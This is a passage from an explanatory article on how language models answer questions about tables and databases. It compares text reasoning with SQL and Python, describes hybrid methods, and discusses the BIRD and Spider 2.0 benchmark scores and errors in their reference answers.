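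Python makes it easier to clean up such cells inside the program, which is one reason Pyo and colleagues use it. They tell the model to convert text to numbers and to treat anything that won't convert as missing. But unless an earlier step strips the asterisk, the USA's silvers would count as missing. The answer to Q2 would still be right, because the USA has too many golds to qualify, but Q3, which asks for the nation with the most silvers, would return CHN instead of USA.

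Zhang and colleagues traced 34% of the SQL errors they examined to complicated columns or cells. In one table, a runner's rank was recorded as "null", so the query sorted the runners wrongly and returned the wrong Kenyan runner. In a badminton table, a single cell lists three players. To find the number of players, the query counted one row and returned 1, while the model that answered directly returned 3.

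Ambiguous questions and column names caused another 21% of the errors. One question asks which nation "finished higher" in 2000, Greenland or Mexico. Greenland came 3rd and Mexico 5th, but the query selected the larger number and returned Mexico. A model given the cell values "3rd" and "5th" can infer that lower numbers are better. T5 worked mainly from the column names, and the name "2000" doesn't show that the column holds rankings.

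Another 15% of the errors came from questions that are awkward to express in SQL, such as one about the longest run of consecutive wins, or from results that needed rewording. For example, if a question asks whether something is "longer or shorter", a query may return 1 when the expected answer is "longer", a problem that a model answering in text doesn't have.

### Combining the two routes

Each method gets some questions right that the other misses, so many systems run both and choose between the answers. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to choose using features such as table length, question wording and each model's confidence. Pyo and colleagues trained a small language model to choose using only the table and the question.

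Wang and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o-mini on WTQ-L, a long-table version of WikiTableQuestions, and on BirdQA, which has much larger tables. The table's last column gives the score of a perfect chooser, which would be right whenever either answer was right.

| Study and test | Best single route | With a chooser | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, WikiTableQuestions | 64.7% (SQL) | 71.6% | 77.5% |
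| Pyo and colleagues, WikiTableQuestions | about 82% (text) | 84.3% | about 89% |
| Wang and colleagues, WTQ-L | 58.1% (text) | 62.0% | 69.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, BirdQA | 69.7% (SQL) | 69.0% | 77.6% |

Choosing between the two methods helped most when they were about equally good. On BirdQA, the chooser did slightly worse than always using SQL, and it cost 3.76 times as much because it ran more than one system on every question. The gap between the last two columns is 5 to 9 points, so recognising the right answer is still hard even when one of the candidates is correct.

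Mix SC, a 2024 method, collects several answers from text reasoning and several from Python, then returns the most common one. Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 73.6% for it on WikiTableQuestions.

Other systems choose one method before answering, which takes less computation. *TableMaster* (2025) has the model reason in text if the table is small or has no numbers, and write a program otherwise. Wang and colleagues set a boundary for each model at the table size where they can no longer be confident that its accuracy is within 10 points of its score on small tables. They set another boundary for questions that need sorting, counting or arithmetic. The model reads tables below the boundary in full, shortens larger ones before reading them, and writes a program when the table won't fit in its input. Prompting the model to choose the method worked less well, scoring 60.4% on WTQ-L and 66.8%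 on BirdQA.

Hyeon and colleagues always run text reasoning, then use a small network to decide whether to try Python or SQL first. If the program's answer agrees with the text answer, they skip the other language. Another small network scores the candidate answers, and a large model decides the unclear cases. On one of their two benchmarks, this method beat three earlier hybrids with every model of 7 billion parameters or fewer, raising Llama 3.2 3B from 59.7% to 73.6%. However, Zhang and colleagues' simpler method did better with GPT-4o (95.1% against 90.3%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (96.5% against 95.1%). Elaborate combinations seem to help weak models more than strong ones.

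TabTrim combines programs and text reasoning differently, using SQL only in training. Guo and colleagues ran correct SQL queries one clause at a time and used the smaller table left after each clause to train a model that removes irrelevant rows and columns. A language model then reasons in text over the trimmed table to answer the question. Trimming raised Qwen3-8B's score on WikiTableQuestions from 52.2% to 78.1%, and Table-R1's from 77.5% to 84.9%.

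### Calling a language model inside a query

A query can also ask a language model about individual cells. Suppose the question is "How many silver medals did the monarchies win?" The medal table doesn't say which nations are monarchies, so ordinary SQL can't answer. A query with a language model inside it could be

`SELECT SUM(Silver) FROM medals WHERE LLM('Is this country a monarchy?', Nation) = 'yes'`

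The language model uses its knowledge and judgment to answer yes for GBR and no for the other three, and the database adds up the silvers and returns 4. The drawback is that a table with a million different entries could need a million calls to the model.

Binder, a 2023 system, applied this idea to questions about tables. In Guo and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 54.8% on WikiTableQuestions, barely above the 54.3% the model scored by answering directly. On TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a statement about a table is true, Binder raised the score from 77.4% to 83.3%.

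Commercial databases now offer such functions. *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) tests whether models can use the ones in Snowflake, a cloud database. Each model could explore the database, run queries and read the functions' documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.1%, while the best open model scored 58.1%. Three systems designed for ordinary SQL were more elaborate but did no better than this set-up with the same model.

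### Databases too large to read

The BIRD benchmark tests how well models write SQL for databases too large for a language model to read in full. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports 12,751 questions on 95 databases totaling 33.4 gigabytes. That averages about 350 megabytes per database, or very roughly 90 million tokens. Some questions come with a note explaining a term or a rule.

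GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD's test questions in 2023. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reported 80.04% for Gemini-SQL2, a Google system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 got about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. By August, Thinking Machines reported a top leaderboard score of 82% and said that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 could score in the mid-80s. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

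Progress has been faster on Spider 2.0, which uses databases from real companies, often with more than 1,000 columns. Correct queries can run to over 100 lines. Lei and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Spider 2.0*. Their agent, running on OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 21.3% of the tasks, compared with 73.0% of BIRD and 91.2% of the original Spider. On the leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page, the top score for the 547 questions that run on Snowflake is now 90.31%, and the next two systems have 86.28% and 84.10%.

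The software around the model accounts for part of that gain. With Claude Sonnet 4, the benchmark's own agent scores 25.78% and a system from the Chinese company Meituan scores 61.43%. The benchmark's maintainers have published all the correct answers, so developers can tune their systems to them. Accuracy on a new company's database could be considerably lower than 90%.

### Wrong answers in the benchmarks

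Errors in the reference queries make all of these scores less certain. Jin and Zhu found faults in more than half of the BIRD and Spider 2.0 questions they audited. To measure how much the faults change the rankings, they checked 100 of BIRD's development questions, corrected the 48 that needed changes, and retested 16 open-source systems.

| System | Original questions | Corrected questions | Rank before | Rank after |
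|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7th | tied 1st |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | not given | one place lower |

Twelve of the 16 systems scored higher after the corrections. CHESS gained so much partly because several reference queries counted duplicate rows, and it had lost marks for leaving them out, as the questions required. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). With only 100 questions and 16 systems, a new sample might give a somewhat different order, but a gain of 19 points is too large to be due to chance.

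Error rates differ between audits. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports correcting 412 questions, about 27% of BIRD's development set, mostly by changing only the SQL. Jin and Zhu's rate is higher partly because they also used an AI agent to look for faults. Alrashed and colleagues found that faulty reference labels caused over two thirds of their query-writing system's apparent failures on BIRD and two other benchmarks.

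Wrong reference queries can also inflate a score if a system learns to copy their quirks. For seven of the Spider 2.0 questions that Jin and Zhu checked, an answer counts as correct only if the query removes quotation marks from the output, although this requirement isn't in the questions. A system that scores 90% has probably learned conventions like this one. The maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had copied them, and may have fixed some of the errors.

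Zhu and colleagues' trained model matches BIRD's human score when it chooses its answer by voting among 16 attempts. The comparison is loose because the human score comes from BIRD's original test questions, while the model was tested on a corrected set of different BIRD questions. Still, a model that writes SQL now does about as well as trained people on single, clearly worded questions.

Real users often ask vague questions and change their minds once they see a result. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models in conversations where they must handle ambiguous requests, recover from failed queries and adapt when the user's needs change.
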